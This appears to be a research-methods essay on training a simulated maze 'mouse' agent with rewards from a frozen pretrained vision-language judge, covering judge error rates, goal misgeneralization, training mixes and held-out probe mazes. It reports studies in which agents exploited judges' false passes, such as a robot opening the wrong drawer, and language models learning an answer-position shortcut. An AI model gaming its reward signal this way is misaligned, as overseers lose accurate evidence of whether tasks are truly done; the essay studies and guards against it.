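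The judge's rewards also depended on how the simulator drew the scene. In MountainCar, a simple game in which a car must climb a hill, CLIP's reward was highest near the top but uneven elsewhere, and the agent failed to learn. After the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, without changing the physics, agents succeeded in every run for most regularization strengths. The way a maze is drawn could cause similar problems for the mouse's judge, so the experimenter should settle the rendering before measuring anything else.

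Checks on fixed images did not fully predict what agents would learn. When Rocamonde and colleagues tried larger versions of CLIP on the kneeling task, the EPIC distance fell smoothly, but the success rate stayed at 0% for the three smaller models and rose to 100% for the largest. Baumli and colleagues found that agents improved more gradually as the judge got larger. They tested judges of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in a simulated house where agents had to find, lift and move objects.

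Baumli and colleagues also saw no sign, within their training budget, of true reward falling while the judge's reward kept rising. Both results are encouraging, but they come from particular judges and tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues later compared the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on two robot tasks, and the larger model gave results that were no better or were worse. A judge's size is therefore a reason to try it, but the experimenter still has to measure its errors.

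### Why a frozen judge can give worse rewards over time

Freezing the judge keeps its answer to any given video the same, but the videos change as the mouse learns. Suppose that failures fall into several kinds, such as getting lost or stopping beside a yellow sponge. If q_k is the share of failures that are of kind k, and f_k is the judge's false-pass rate for that kind, the overall rate is:

f = Σ q_k f_k

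Freezing the judge fixes f_k, the rate at which it passes failures of type k, but not q_k, the share of failures that are of that type. In an invented example, the judge passes 1% of ordinary failures and 90% of those that end beside the sponge. Early in training, only 1% of failures end there, so the overall rate f is about 2%. Stopping at the sponge is usually rewarded, so the mouse learns to do it more often. Once 60% of failures end there, f is about 54%, although the judge has not changed.

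Liu and colleagues measured how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the agent's behaviour. On a faucet-closing task, their judge graded every success and failure correctly when the robot arm was close to its position in expert videos. When the arm was far from that position, the judge missed 80% of successes (a miss rate of 0.8) and passed 20% of failures (a false-pass rate of 0.2). This was a small diagnostic test on one task, but an agent that learns from scratch will spend much of its time in positions far from the expert's.

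In Assemble-Nut, a simulated task from the same benchmark, a robot arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Gumbsch and colleagues trained an agent on this task using only rewards from a frozen Qwen3-VL model, which in this experiment graded the video so far at every time step. The agent could also draw on a policy already trained on demonstrations. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never placed the nut on the peg. The task was learnable, since agents that received true rewards at the end of each run reached peak success rates of roughly 60–80% across the four tasks from this benchmark.

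The judge's error rates before training did not look especially alarming at first. Gumbsch and colleagues cut expert demonstrations into clips ending at every time step, and the judge wrongly passed 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished. But it passed only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg. If k is the share of cases that are true successes, the share of passes that are false is:

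(1 − k) f / [(1 − k) f + k (1 − m)]

With these rates, about 90% of passes would be false even if half of all cases were successes. The judge was more likely to reward an unfinished task than a finished one, so the reward gave the agent little incentive to finish. The rates come from demonstrations and may have been different on the agent's own runs, so we can't tell from this case how much of the failure came from the agent exploiting false passes and how much from the judge missing real successes.

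Schroeder and colleagues separated these two problems across a larger set of tasks. They trained agents from scratch on 40 robot tasks, in four simulators and on a real robot, with each judge as the only source of reward. They then compared two measures, each averaged over runs. Perceived success is the highest progress score the judge gave in a run, and true success is the highest true reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates that the agent has learned to exploit the judge's errors. If both are low, the judge usually scores unfinished tasks as unfinished, but its rewards are too flat or noisy for the agent to learn from.

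With SOLE-R1, the researchers' own judge, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini 3 Pro. In most failures with the two general-purpose models, perceived success was high but true success was low, whereas in most failures with SOLE-R1 both were low. The researchers also reviewed 100 runs by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Wrongly inferring success was the main cause of 42% of failures with GPT-5 and 38% with Gemini, but only 9% with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often overlooked a brief event, such as the gripper touching an object.

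SOLE-R1's advantage came partly from training on realistic unsuccessful runs. When the researchers removed those runs from its training data, agents exploited its errors much more often. Using the highest progress in each run makes perceived success sensitive to a single bad estimate, but an agent can also exploit a single bad estimate.

An agent can exploit its judge in this way even while its true success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer as its frozen judge. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The judge therefore caused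 most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Robometer had looked accurate before training. Given one random success and one random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, this fell to about 54%, close to chance. Most of the other failures involved little progress and were easy to recognize, so they kept the overall figure high.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If π₀ is the starting policy, r(run) is the judge's reward for a run and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces each run with probability:

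π(run) ∝ π₀(run) · e^(r(run)/β)

Training makes runs with higher rewards more common. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it can replace. Wrong-drawer runs had an average reward of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32. The wrong drawer didn't need a higher reward than the right one, because both outcomes could become more common by replacing runs in which the robot opened nothing.

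### Checks before the goal test

The experimenter can use this to test a judge before training any mice. Luo and colleagues collected one batch of runs from the starting policy, labeled each outcome, and scored every run with the judge. They then compared the average reward of each suspicious kind of failure with that of the runs it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. They used it to predict correctly whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their main studies, and made seven of those predictions before training.

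For the mouse, the simulator can label the runs. The experimenter should collect runs from an untrained mouse in the training mazes and add scripted runs that reach the cheese, stop just short of it or end beside other objects. An untrained mouse alone may produce too few successes to measure the miss rate. If α is above 0, the scripted runs should also include visits to an empty corner. With binary rewards, the average reward for a kind of failure is its false-pass rate. If the judge passes 10% of the untrained mouse's runs overall but 60% of those that end at the sponge, the mouse will probably learn to visit the sponge more often.

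If the judge passes none of n independent failures, its true false-pass rate f could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that f is below 1% therefore takes about 300 failures without a false pass. This applies separately to each kind of failure, because a judge that catches many easy failures may still miss the sponge case.

False passes should have a stricter limit than misses. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards (2024)*, simulated judges that made only false passes reduced the agents' final scores more than judges that made only misses. Gumbsch and colleagues' rewritten prompts also produced better policies, even though the judge missed many successes with them. Misses can still bias a goal test if they are unevenly distributed. If the judge recognizes every success in the corner but only half of those elsewhere, the mouse gets much less reward for finding cheese in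 the distinguishing levels than the experimenter intended. The miss rate should therefore be similar wherever the cheese is.

The experimenter then trains a few pilot mice on each mix and repeats the measurements on runs from the last tenth of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a "newly rewarded failure rate" to separate failures that arise during training from weaknesses the model already had. A similar measure for the mouse is the share of training mazes in which the trained mouse earns a false pass but the untrained mouse does not.

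Late in training, the false-pass rate can be misleading on its own. Suppose 950 of 1,000 late runs reach the cheese, and the judge passes all of them along with 20 of the 50 failures. The false-pass rate is 40%, but only about 2% of the rewards are false. Those 20 passes may have little effect if they are scattered, but if they all occur at the sponge, the mouse may be starting to learn a second goal, so the experimenter should watch those runs.

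A rule for abandoning the judge should be in writing before the pilot begins. The exact limits are a matter of judgment, but a reasonable rule for the mouse would be to abandon the judge if any of the following happens:

- Before training, it passes some recognizable kind of failure more often than it passes the untrained mouse's runs overall.
- Its miss rate differs by more than 10 percentage points between mazes with cheese in the corner and mazes with cheese elsewhere.
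- Late in training, more than 2% of its passes are false, or its false passes are concentrated on one kind of failure.
- The pilot mice reach the cheese in fewer than 90% of training mazes, although mice trained on the simulator's true reward do better.

At α = 0, the corner-checking judge described earlier would still meet all the requirements that apply to the training mazes, so the experimenter needs to measure its accuracy in new conditions separately. At α = 0.1, it would fail, and the experimenter should then reject it for every mix, including α = 0, because comparing the mixes requires using the same judge for all of them.

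Limiting how far training moves the policy is unlikely to fix a judge that fails. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting behaviour, so smaller policy changes only slowed the increase. Changing the reward worked better. After each run, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A change like this creates a new judge, so the experimenter has to repeat the checks and retrain all the mice from scratch. The experimenter also has to decide on the change before anyone looks at the held-out runs, or they could keep replacing judges until the mice show the expected goal.

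## Varying the training environments under an unchanged reward

Once a judge has passed these checks, the experimenter keeps it fixed and changes the mazes. A mouse that runs to the corner loses reward when the cheese is elsewhere. If such mazes are rare, its average loss is small, and training may never correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reasoning and tests it in mazes much like the mouse's.

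### Which mazes distinguish the goals

Their definitions compare policies within one level. Let V(π; θ) be the expected true return of policy π in level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C of the true return available there:

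max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ) > C

If the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else, a mouse that ignores reachable cheese misses a reward of 1, so the maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 1. Let α be the probability that a training level is C-distinguishing, with all other training levels non-distinguishing, and let β be the probability that a level in the new environment is C-distinguishing. Misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0 and most harmful when β is close to 1.

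Moving the cheese away from the corner doesn't always produce a distinguishing maze. If the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, and the run continues after the mouse touches it, a corner-seeking mouse collects it on the way. If walls cut off the cheese, no mouse can reach it and all policies are equally good. If walls cut off the corner instead, every policy does equally badly at the proxy goal, including some that ignore the cheese, so the maze meets the definition of distinguishing. But a corner-seeking mouse can't reach the corner, so the maze reveals little about it.

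Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly ignored these exceptions and counted a maze as distinguishing if the cheese was away from the corner. In about 7% of the mazes they generated that way, the mouse had no path to the cheese. They point out that such mazes only weaken the training signal, as if α were slightly lower. With a pretrained judge, the same mazes could do harm, because the judge might pass a run to the empty corner when no correct pass is possible. A shortest-path search can identify these mazes so that they can be removed before training.

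### How rare is too rare

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and define the optimization slack, ε, as how far the trained policy's average return may fall short of the best. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed mix. If α ≤ ε, then some policy within ε of the best training return is optimal for the proxy goal in the new environment and loses more than βC of the true return there.

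The proof constructs such a policy by having it pursue the proxy goal in every level. By definition, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is at most ε. In the new environment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

Suppose α = 0.02, ε = 0.03, β = 1 and C = 0.9. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.02 in training, which is within the slack, and more than 0.9 when the cheese moves. The theorem shows that such a mouse is possible, but whether training produces it depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

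An α above ε does not guarantee safety either, because a mouse can pursue the proxy goal in some mazes and not others. With correct rewards of 1 and 0, the mouse loses a reward of 1 in each distinguishing maze it fails. A mouse within ε of the best return can therefore fail up to a fraction ε/α of the distinguishing mazes. If α = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, it can fail up to half of them.

Their second theorem concerns a different training method, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best return available there minus the return the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, rather than drawing them from a fixed mix, and the agent trains to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps giving it mazes where ignoring the cheese loses a lot of return, however rare those mazes were originally.

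The theorem guarantees that, for any α and β, a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true return in the new environment. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The guarantee is weaker when part of the level is hidden.

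Picking the levels with the lowest return would not work, because mazes with unreachable cheese have the lowest return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, such mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, and the agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

Minimax regret is a poor way to test the effect of α because the adversary changes the mix of mazes as the mouse learns, though it may be a good way to train the mouse. The judge's errors could also distort the adversary's choice of mazes. One of the regret estimates in the study subtracts the policy's recent average return in a level from the highest return ever obtained there. If the judge once passed a run in a maze with unreachable cheese, that maze would appear to have high regret, and the adversary would keep choosing it. The guarantee would also apply to the judge's reward, which may not be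 the true one. For the goal test, the experimenter should therefore draw mazes at random from a fixed mix, a standard method called domain randomization.

### How many distinguishing levels agents have needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid games, with α set to 0, 1 and values from 0.00001 to 0.1. In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the agent earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Each game's code supplied the correct reward.

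Langosco and colleagues had earlier run two similar sweeps, also with correct rewards. In CoinRun, they varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. In their maze, they varied the size of the region around the top-right corner where the cheese could appear, from 1 to 16. The table gives the results for agents trained on a fixed mix.

| Game | What varied in training | Result in levels that separate the goals |
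|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | α | Agents pursued the corner until α reached about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | α | Agents pursued the cheese from about 1% |
| Keys and chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | α | Agents collected too many keys until α reached about 10% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Share of levels with a randomly placed coin | Agents did far better at 2%, and better still with more |
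| Maze (Langosco and colleagues) | Size of the cheese region | Agents improved gradually but relied on position until the region was quite large |

The CoinRun result is the most encouraging. Those experiments usually used 100,000 training levels, so 2% is only 2,000. But the same share would have been too small in the corner maze, so an experimenter can't assume that a share α that is safe in one game will be safe in another.

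The amount of training also matters. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for longer in the dish game, those at α = 0.001 gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should reduce ε. At lower values of α, longer training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps reduced misgeneralization less than most of the minimax-regret methods did in 200 million.

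Which goal the agent learns also depends on how conspicuous the proxy is in its input. In the dish game, the input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The main experiments marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the dish was also marked on just one grid, with the same levels and rewards, agents did reasonably well even at small values of α.

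The minimax-regret methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them avoided misgeneralization at α = 0.01. The strongest version could edit levels as well as select them, and used the exact best return for each level. It did well at every positive α in all three games. But when it had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than the fixed mix in the keys game because the estimates were biased.

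A different problem with the region sweep is that its mazes distinguish the cheese from the exact corner but not from the area around it. If the region is a square with sides of k squares, and we ignore walls, the cheese misses the exact corner in a share 1 − 1/k² of mazes, which is 75% at k = 2 and about 94% at k = 4. Yet agents continued to use position as a guide, probably because the cheese was still near the corner. A mouse that runs to the corner and then looks around for cheese would lose very little reward in these mazes.

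Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar. In their distinguishing training levels, they kept the cheese within a region near the corner, then tested agents with cheese anywhere. Agents trained on a fixed mix did poorly at every region size the researchers tried. The cheese should therefore appear all over the mouse's distinguishing mazes, and the experimenter should report where it appeared as well as α.

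### What judge errors do to the sweep

All of these results depend on correct rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. With a pretrained judge, the experimenter can measure how wrong the reward is and calculate how the error changes the sweep.

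Compare a mouse that always reaches the cheese with one that always runs to the top-right corner. In non-distinguishing mazes, they make the same runs and receive the same verdicts, whatever errors the judge makes. In a distinguishing maze, the cheese-seeking mouse succeeds and passes with probability 1 − m. The corner-seeking mouse fails and passes with probability f. Distinguishing mazes make up a share α of training, so the cheese-seeking mouse's advantage in average reward is:

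α[(1 − m) − f] = α(1 − m − f)

Here m and f are the judge's error rates on distinguishing mazes, and f is its false-pass rate for runs that end at the empty corner. Its false-pass rate over all failures could be much lower. The formula also assumes the reward comes at the end of a run of fixed length, so neither mouse gains by arriving sooner.

In an invented example, the judge has m = 0.10 and f = 0.45 in distinguishing mazes, so 1 − m − f = 0.45. The table compares the judge's reward with the simulator's correct reward. The last two columns show the largest share of distinguishing mazes in which a mouse could run to the corner and still earn within 0.01 of the cheese-seeking mouse's average reward.

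| α | Advantage, simulator reward | Advantage, judge reward | Corner runs within slack, simulator | Corner runs within slack, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All | All |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 50% | All |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 4% | 9% |

At α = 0.02, the judge's errors bring a mouse that always runs to the corner within the slack, although the simulator's reward would have ruled it out. The experimenter would have to raise α to about 0.044 to recover an advantage of 0.02 with this judge. At α = 0.25, the judge's errors matter less because the remaining advantage is large compared with the slack.

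Real mice are less consistent, so suppose the cheese-seeking mouse succeeds in a share s of distinguishing mazes and the corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by accident in a share a. If the judge passes all their failures at the same rate, the advantage becomes α(s − a)(1 − m − f). The judge shrinks any difference in true success by the same factor, 1 − m − f.

If m + f = 1, the judge passes successes and failures equally often, so the reward in distinguishing mazes doesn't favour the cheese over the corner. If m + f is greater than 1, the advantage is negative and the corner earns more reward on average. The corner-checking judge described earlier is the extreme case. In distinguishing mazes it rejects every run that ends at the cheese and passes every run that ends in the corner, so m = f = 1 and the advantage is −α. Adding more distinguishing mazes would then strengthen the wrong goal.

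This can happen with real judges. The judge whose rewards failed to train a robot to place a nut on a peg had an m + f of 1.047 on the demonstration clips, although its f was only 0.053.

The average advantage can also hide a pattern in the errors. A false-pass rate of 0.45 might mean that the judge passes an empty corner in every maze with pale walls and in none with dark walls. A mouse could then learn to run to the corner in pale mazes and to the cheese in dark ones. If the judge misses cheese equally often in both kinds of maze, this mouse would earn a reward in 94.5% of distinguishing mazes, compared with 90% for a mouse that always seeks the cheese. The best policy for this judge is therefore neither of the two that the formula compares.

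### When no training maze separates the goals

At α = 0 the advantage is zero for any judge, even a perfect one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that behaviour can distinguish two goals outside training but not in it. The paper proves in general that training in such an environment may cause goal misgeneralization. Which of the two goals the mouse learns depends on its inductive bias and on chance.

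The resulting behaviour can still be consistent. Brown and Young trained many of their agents in mazes with only one object, then gave them a choice between two. The reward had never favoured one object over another in such a choice. They then gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

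Different networks can also resolve the same ambiguity differently. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* compares two ways of training language models on the same 1,266 maths questions. One always puts the correct answer at option A, which corresponds to α = 0, and the other shuffles the options. The paper tests both sets of models on new shuffled questions. After shuffled training, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. Larger models in the same family kept their high accuracy despite the same biased training.

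### Crossing the reward with the training mix

The experimenter can separate the effect of the judge from that of the mazes by training one group of mice on the judge's reward and another on the simulator's, at each of several training mixes. Reasonable values are α = 0, 0.02 and 0.25. At 0, the mazes provide no information about which goal is right. At 0.02, the share that worked in CoinRun, the signal may be weak enough for the judge's errors to change the outcome. At 0.25, well above the thresholds in the grid games, a mouse with correct rewards should learn to find the cheese.

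Each of the six combinations needs several mice with different random seeds, since chance affects what each mouse learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds in their corner maze, which here would mean 48 mice. Mice with the same seed should start with the same network weights and, at the same α, train on the same sequence of mazes. The total amount of training must also be equal, so distinguishing mazes should replace ordinary ones. The experimenter should mix them in throughout training, because Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal, and that reversing the order could change the final preferences.

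The mice trained on the simulator's reward show how the mazes affect learning without judge errors. If these mice still run to the corner after training at α = 0.25, the experimenter should look for the cause in the network, the amount of training or the mazes. At any given α, the judge's errors in training account for any consistent difference between these mice and the judge-trained mice.

With the invented judge, the two groups should behave similarly at α = 0 if the judge makes few errors in ordinary mazes. At α = 0.02, more of the judge-trained mice should run to the corner. At 0.25, most mice in both groups should go to the cheese. If raising α makes the judge-trained mice more likely to run to the corner and the others less likely, the judge probably favours the corner in distinguishing mazes. The experimenter needs separate tests in held-out mazes to establish what each mouse is pursuing.

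Two more groups would help explain a difference at α = 0.02. One trains on the simulator's reward at α = 0.009, which gives the cheese-seeking mouse the same average advantage as the judge does at 0.02. The other trains at α = 0.02 with the simulator's verdicts randomly reversed at the judge's error rates. If the judge-trained mice do worse than this second group, the pattern of the judge's errors matters as well as their number. For instance, the mice may have learned in which mazes the judge will pass an empty corner.

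For every training run, the experimenter should log the type of maze, the mouse's final position, and the verdicts of the judge and the simulator. The experimenter can then calculate m separately for cheese in the corner and cheese elsewhere, and f separately for an empty corner and for other failures. These rates need recalculating at several points in training.

Judging every run would slow the experiment considerably. A grid-world agent in the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for 200 million steps in about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. If every run lasts 128 steps, the maximum in that study, a single mouse trained for that long produces about 1.56 million runs. Even at a tenth of a second per video, judging them one after another would take about 43 hours. The experimenter could instead have the judge grade a small sample and train a faster reward model on its answers.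 The mouse would then learn from the reward model, so the experimenter would have to freeze that model and measure its errors in the same way.

### The nearest published experiment

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a reward model of this kind in a maze based on Langosco and colleagues' design. The cheese appeared at random within a region of size 1 to 10 in the top-right corner during training, and could be anywhere in the test mazes. For each region size, they compared an agent trained on the environment's correct reward for 75 million steps with one that switched to a reward based on GPT-4's preferences after two-thirds of those steps.

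Before the switch, the experimenters showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs as text and asked how the learned goal might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from the cheese's location. The experimenters then built mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and collected 158 runs from the partly trained agent. They matched runs from mazes of the same size to make 1,800 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the run it preferred in each. It chose the run shown second in 56% of cases and the one shown first in 43%, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

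The reward model was fitted to 1,412 of the pairs and tested on the other 388. When it predicted a clear preference for one run, GPT-4's label agreed 95% or 97% of the time, depending on which run it was. But it correctly predicted only 52–53% of GPT-4's clear preferences. It correctly predicted 80% of GPT-4's ties, but only 39% of the ties it predicted were ties in GPT-4's labels. The test was not fully independent of the fitting, because only one run in each test pair had to come from a maze kept out of the fitting data.

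These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which could be wrong. In a separate check on 100 trajectories, half of them successful, GPT-4 correctly judged whether the agent had reached the cheese in 77, so its miss rate and false-pass rate add up to 0.46. If GPT-4 had supplied yes/no rewards directly, with the same error rates in the distinguishing mazes, the cheese-seeking mouse's advantage would have been 0.54α, a little over half its advantage under a perfect judge.

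Agents trained with the GPT-4-based reward did better in the test mazes than agents trained with the environment's reward for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. The two groups did about equally well at sizes 1, 8 and 10. All the agents reached the maximum reward in training. The result at size 1 is consistent with the calculation for α = 0, since the cheese was always in the corner during training. In larger regions, the agents trained with the environment's reward already generalized better, so there was less room for improvement. An equal mixture of the two rewards gave no benefit in regions smaller than 4, although the GPT-4-based reward alone helped at sizes 2 and 3.

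These results suggest that a language model's preferences can improve an agent's goal without the agent training in mazes with cheese everywhere. The experiment was meant to test this, but it doesn't separate the judge's effect from other changes. Both agents trained on the correct reward for the first 50 million steps, and habits they formed then may have persisted. The result might have been different if GPT-4's preferences had shaped the reward from the beginning.

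The source of the preferences is a more serious problem for interpreting the comparison. GPT-4 compared runs in mazes with cheese anywhere, so the reward model could learn from cases where the cheese was not in the corner. The agent that continued with the environment's reward got no such information. The improvement might therefore come from those extra mazes, and a reward model fitted to the simulator's labels for the same 158 runs might have helped just as much. Training a third agent on that reward would be a simple test. The two rewards also differed in form, since the environment gave 10 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, while the reward model could give a score at every step.

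Nait El Barj and Sautory describe only one agent of each kind per region, so some of the differences may also be due to chance. Their figures don't show how often the reward model was wrong on the runs the agents made in training, and an experimenter would need that rate to connect the model's errors to the agents' behaviour.

A limited search for later work found no experiment that trains agents from the start on both a frozen judge's reward and the simulator's, uses several training mixes, and records the judge's errors in each kind of level. The recent study with the closest design, on language models and answer position, used the same reward for two versions of the training questions and ran three random seeds, but its reward came from an answer key. The prediction that judge errors multiply the benefit of distinguishing levels by 1 − m − f therefore has not been tested in a full experiment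 of this kind.

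## Held-out environments that show which goal was learned

Mice that seek the cheese and mice that seek the top-right corner may score almost equally well in their training mazes. To find out which goal each mouse learned, the experimenter switches learning off and runs the mouse in held-out mazes where different goals lead to different places. A maze built for this purpose is called a probe.

### Building a probe

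Before running any mice, the experimenter should list the goals they might have learned. Someone who starts looking for a goal after watching the runs will usually find one that fits, because every run ends somewhere. The list might include the cheese, the top-right corner, anything yellow, and any object that the judge wrongly passed during training. Shah and colleagues suggest that for a goal to be attributed to an agent, the agent should come close to the best possible score on some non-trivial task in the new environment.

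The list should also include simple rules that involve no goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent's policy was a decision tree, so the researchers could read its rules, which were essentially to follow the wall and avoid the lava. In any maze where the wall leads to the corner, this agent would appear to be seeking the corner. The rules inside a neural network are much harder to read, so the experimenter needs some mazes where following the wall leads somewhere else.

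Each probe should put the targets of two rival goals far apart, with the mouse starting about equally far from both. If the cheese is three steps away and the corner is thirty, even a mouse that usually prefers the corner might collect the cheese first. Neither target should lie on the only path to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) removed dead ends from their mazes for this reason in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Across the set of probes, the cheese should appear in every part of the maze, or a mouse that tends to turn left might seem to seek cheese.

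The experimenter also has to confirm that the mouse can reach each target. A shortest-path search shows that a route exists, but not that the mouse can follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first checked that their agents performed well in 256 non-distinguishing levels. They then measured how well the agents did at the proxy goal, which was never used in training, in 256 distinguishing levels. Trends in proxy return mirrored those in true return, which suggests that the agents that failed were still competent enough to pursue the proxy.

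That check shows that a mouse can reach the corner, but the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that it could have reached the cheese. To test this, the experimenter can briefly train a copy of the trained mouse on the simulator's correct reward, in separate mazes where the cheese can be anywhere, and keep the original unchanged for the probes. If the copy learns to find the cheese much faster than a new network does, the original probably had the necessary skills.

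Some mazes should leave out one or both targets. The experimenter can remove the corner as a target by filling it with wall.

| Cheese | Top-right corner | What the mazes test |
|---|---|---|
| Present, away from the corner | Open | Which target the mouse reaches first |
| Present, away from the corner | Walled off | Whether the mouse goes to the cheese when it can't reach the corner |
| Absent | Open | Whether the mouse goes to the corner without any cheese in view |
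| Absent | Walled off | What the mouse does when neither target is available |

Mazes without either target can reveal search habits that help a mouse find objects it isn't looking for. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects in their mazes invisible, an agent moving at random took 96 steps on average to reach one. Some trained agents needed only 38, and the researchers did not know how these agents did it. A mouse with a similarly efficient search routine could reach the cheese quite often without being able to recognize it.

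### Measuring accidental success

A CoinRun agent can touch the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which a policy would touch an invisible coin as a baseline. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level misgeneralized somewhat less often than this baseline would predict, so the coin seems to have somewhat influenced even agents that generally ran past it.

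Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a similar baseline in their mazes, which were five squares wide. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first in about 20% of runs, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. How often an agent reaches an object by accident depends on the size and shape of the maze. The experimenter therefore needs to measure this rate in the probes, by hiding the cheese from the mouse while the simulator still records its position.

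If h is the share of runs in which the mouse reaches the cheese first, and b is the share in which it does so when the cheese is invisible, a rough estimate of the share of runs actually directed at the cheese is:

x = (h − b) / (1 − b)

For example, if a mouse reaches the cheese first in 30% of runs and the baseline is 20%, about 12.5% of its runs were directed at the cheese. The formula assumes that the mouse either seeks the cheese successfully or ignores it completely, so it is less useful for a mouse that often gets lost.

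### Separating layout from appearance

A probe can differ from the training mazes in layout (where things are) or appearance (how they look to the mouse and the judge). Moving the cheese changes the layout, while moving the camera, replacing the textures or adding unfamiliar objects changes the appearance. It is easy to change both at once, for example by testing the mouse in a different maze game, but then either change could have caused a failure.

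The same change can also be new to the mouse but ordinary to the judge. If the cheese has always been in the corner, moving it to the middle breaks a regularity that the mouse may rely on. A judge that learned from millions of varied images may recognize a mouse touching cheese just as easily in either place. By contrast, the mouse has always trained on arcade-style graphics, but they may be unlike most of the images in the judge's pretraining, so the judge could make many errors before the experimenter changes anything.

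The experimenter can separate the two kinds of change by crossing them in a two-by-two set of probes. The figures below are invented. All four kinds of maze use wall layouts that did not occur in training.

| | Familiar appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 96% reach the cheese | 91% reach the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere | 12% reach the cheese first, 84% the corner, 4% neither | 11% reach the cheese first, 78% the corner, 11% neither |

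In this example, the new textures make the mouse slightly less competent, but moving the cheese makes its behaviour diverge from the intended goal. An experimenter who compared the familiar mazes only with mazes where both the textures and the cheese's position had changed would see success fall from 96% to 11% and might blame the textures.

Suppose instead that the mouse finds the moved cheese in familiar mazes but runs to the corner when the textures change. It may have learned to seek cheese and also that cheese is usually in the corner, so it goes there when it can't recognize any. Moving the cheese or changing the textures alone would not have revealed this. If the appearance matters, the experimenter should change the camera, textures and objects separately.

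The experimenter needs to test the judge in all four kinds of maze, including the familiar ones. The simulator records every position, so the experimenter can replay a saved run with both sets of textures and show the judge both videos. The mouse moves identically in both, so a consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the textures.

### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem and the red line shows how much can go wrong in a simple probe. They had trained the agent on a yellow line in random positions, so location could not serve as a proxy. Given a choice between the two new objects, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points), not counting runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

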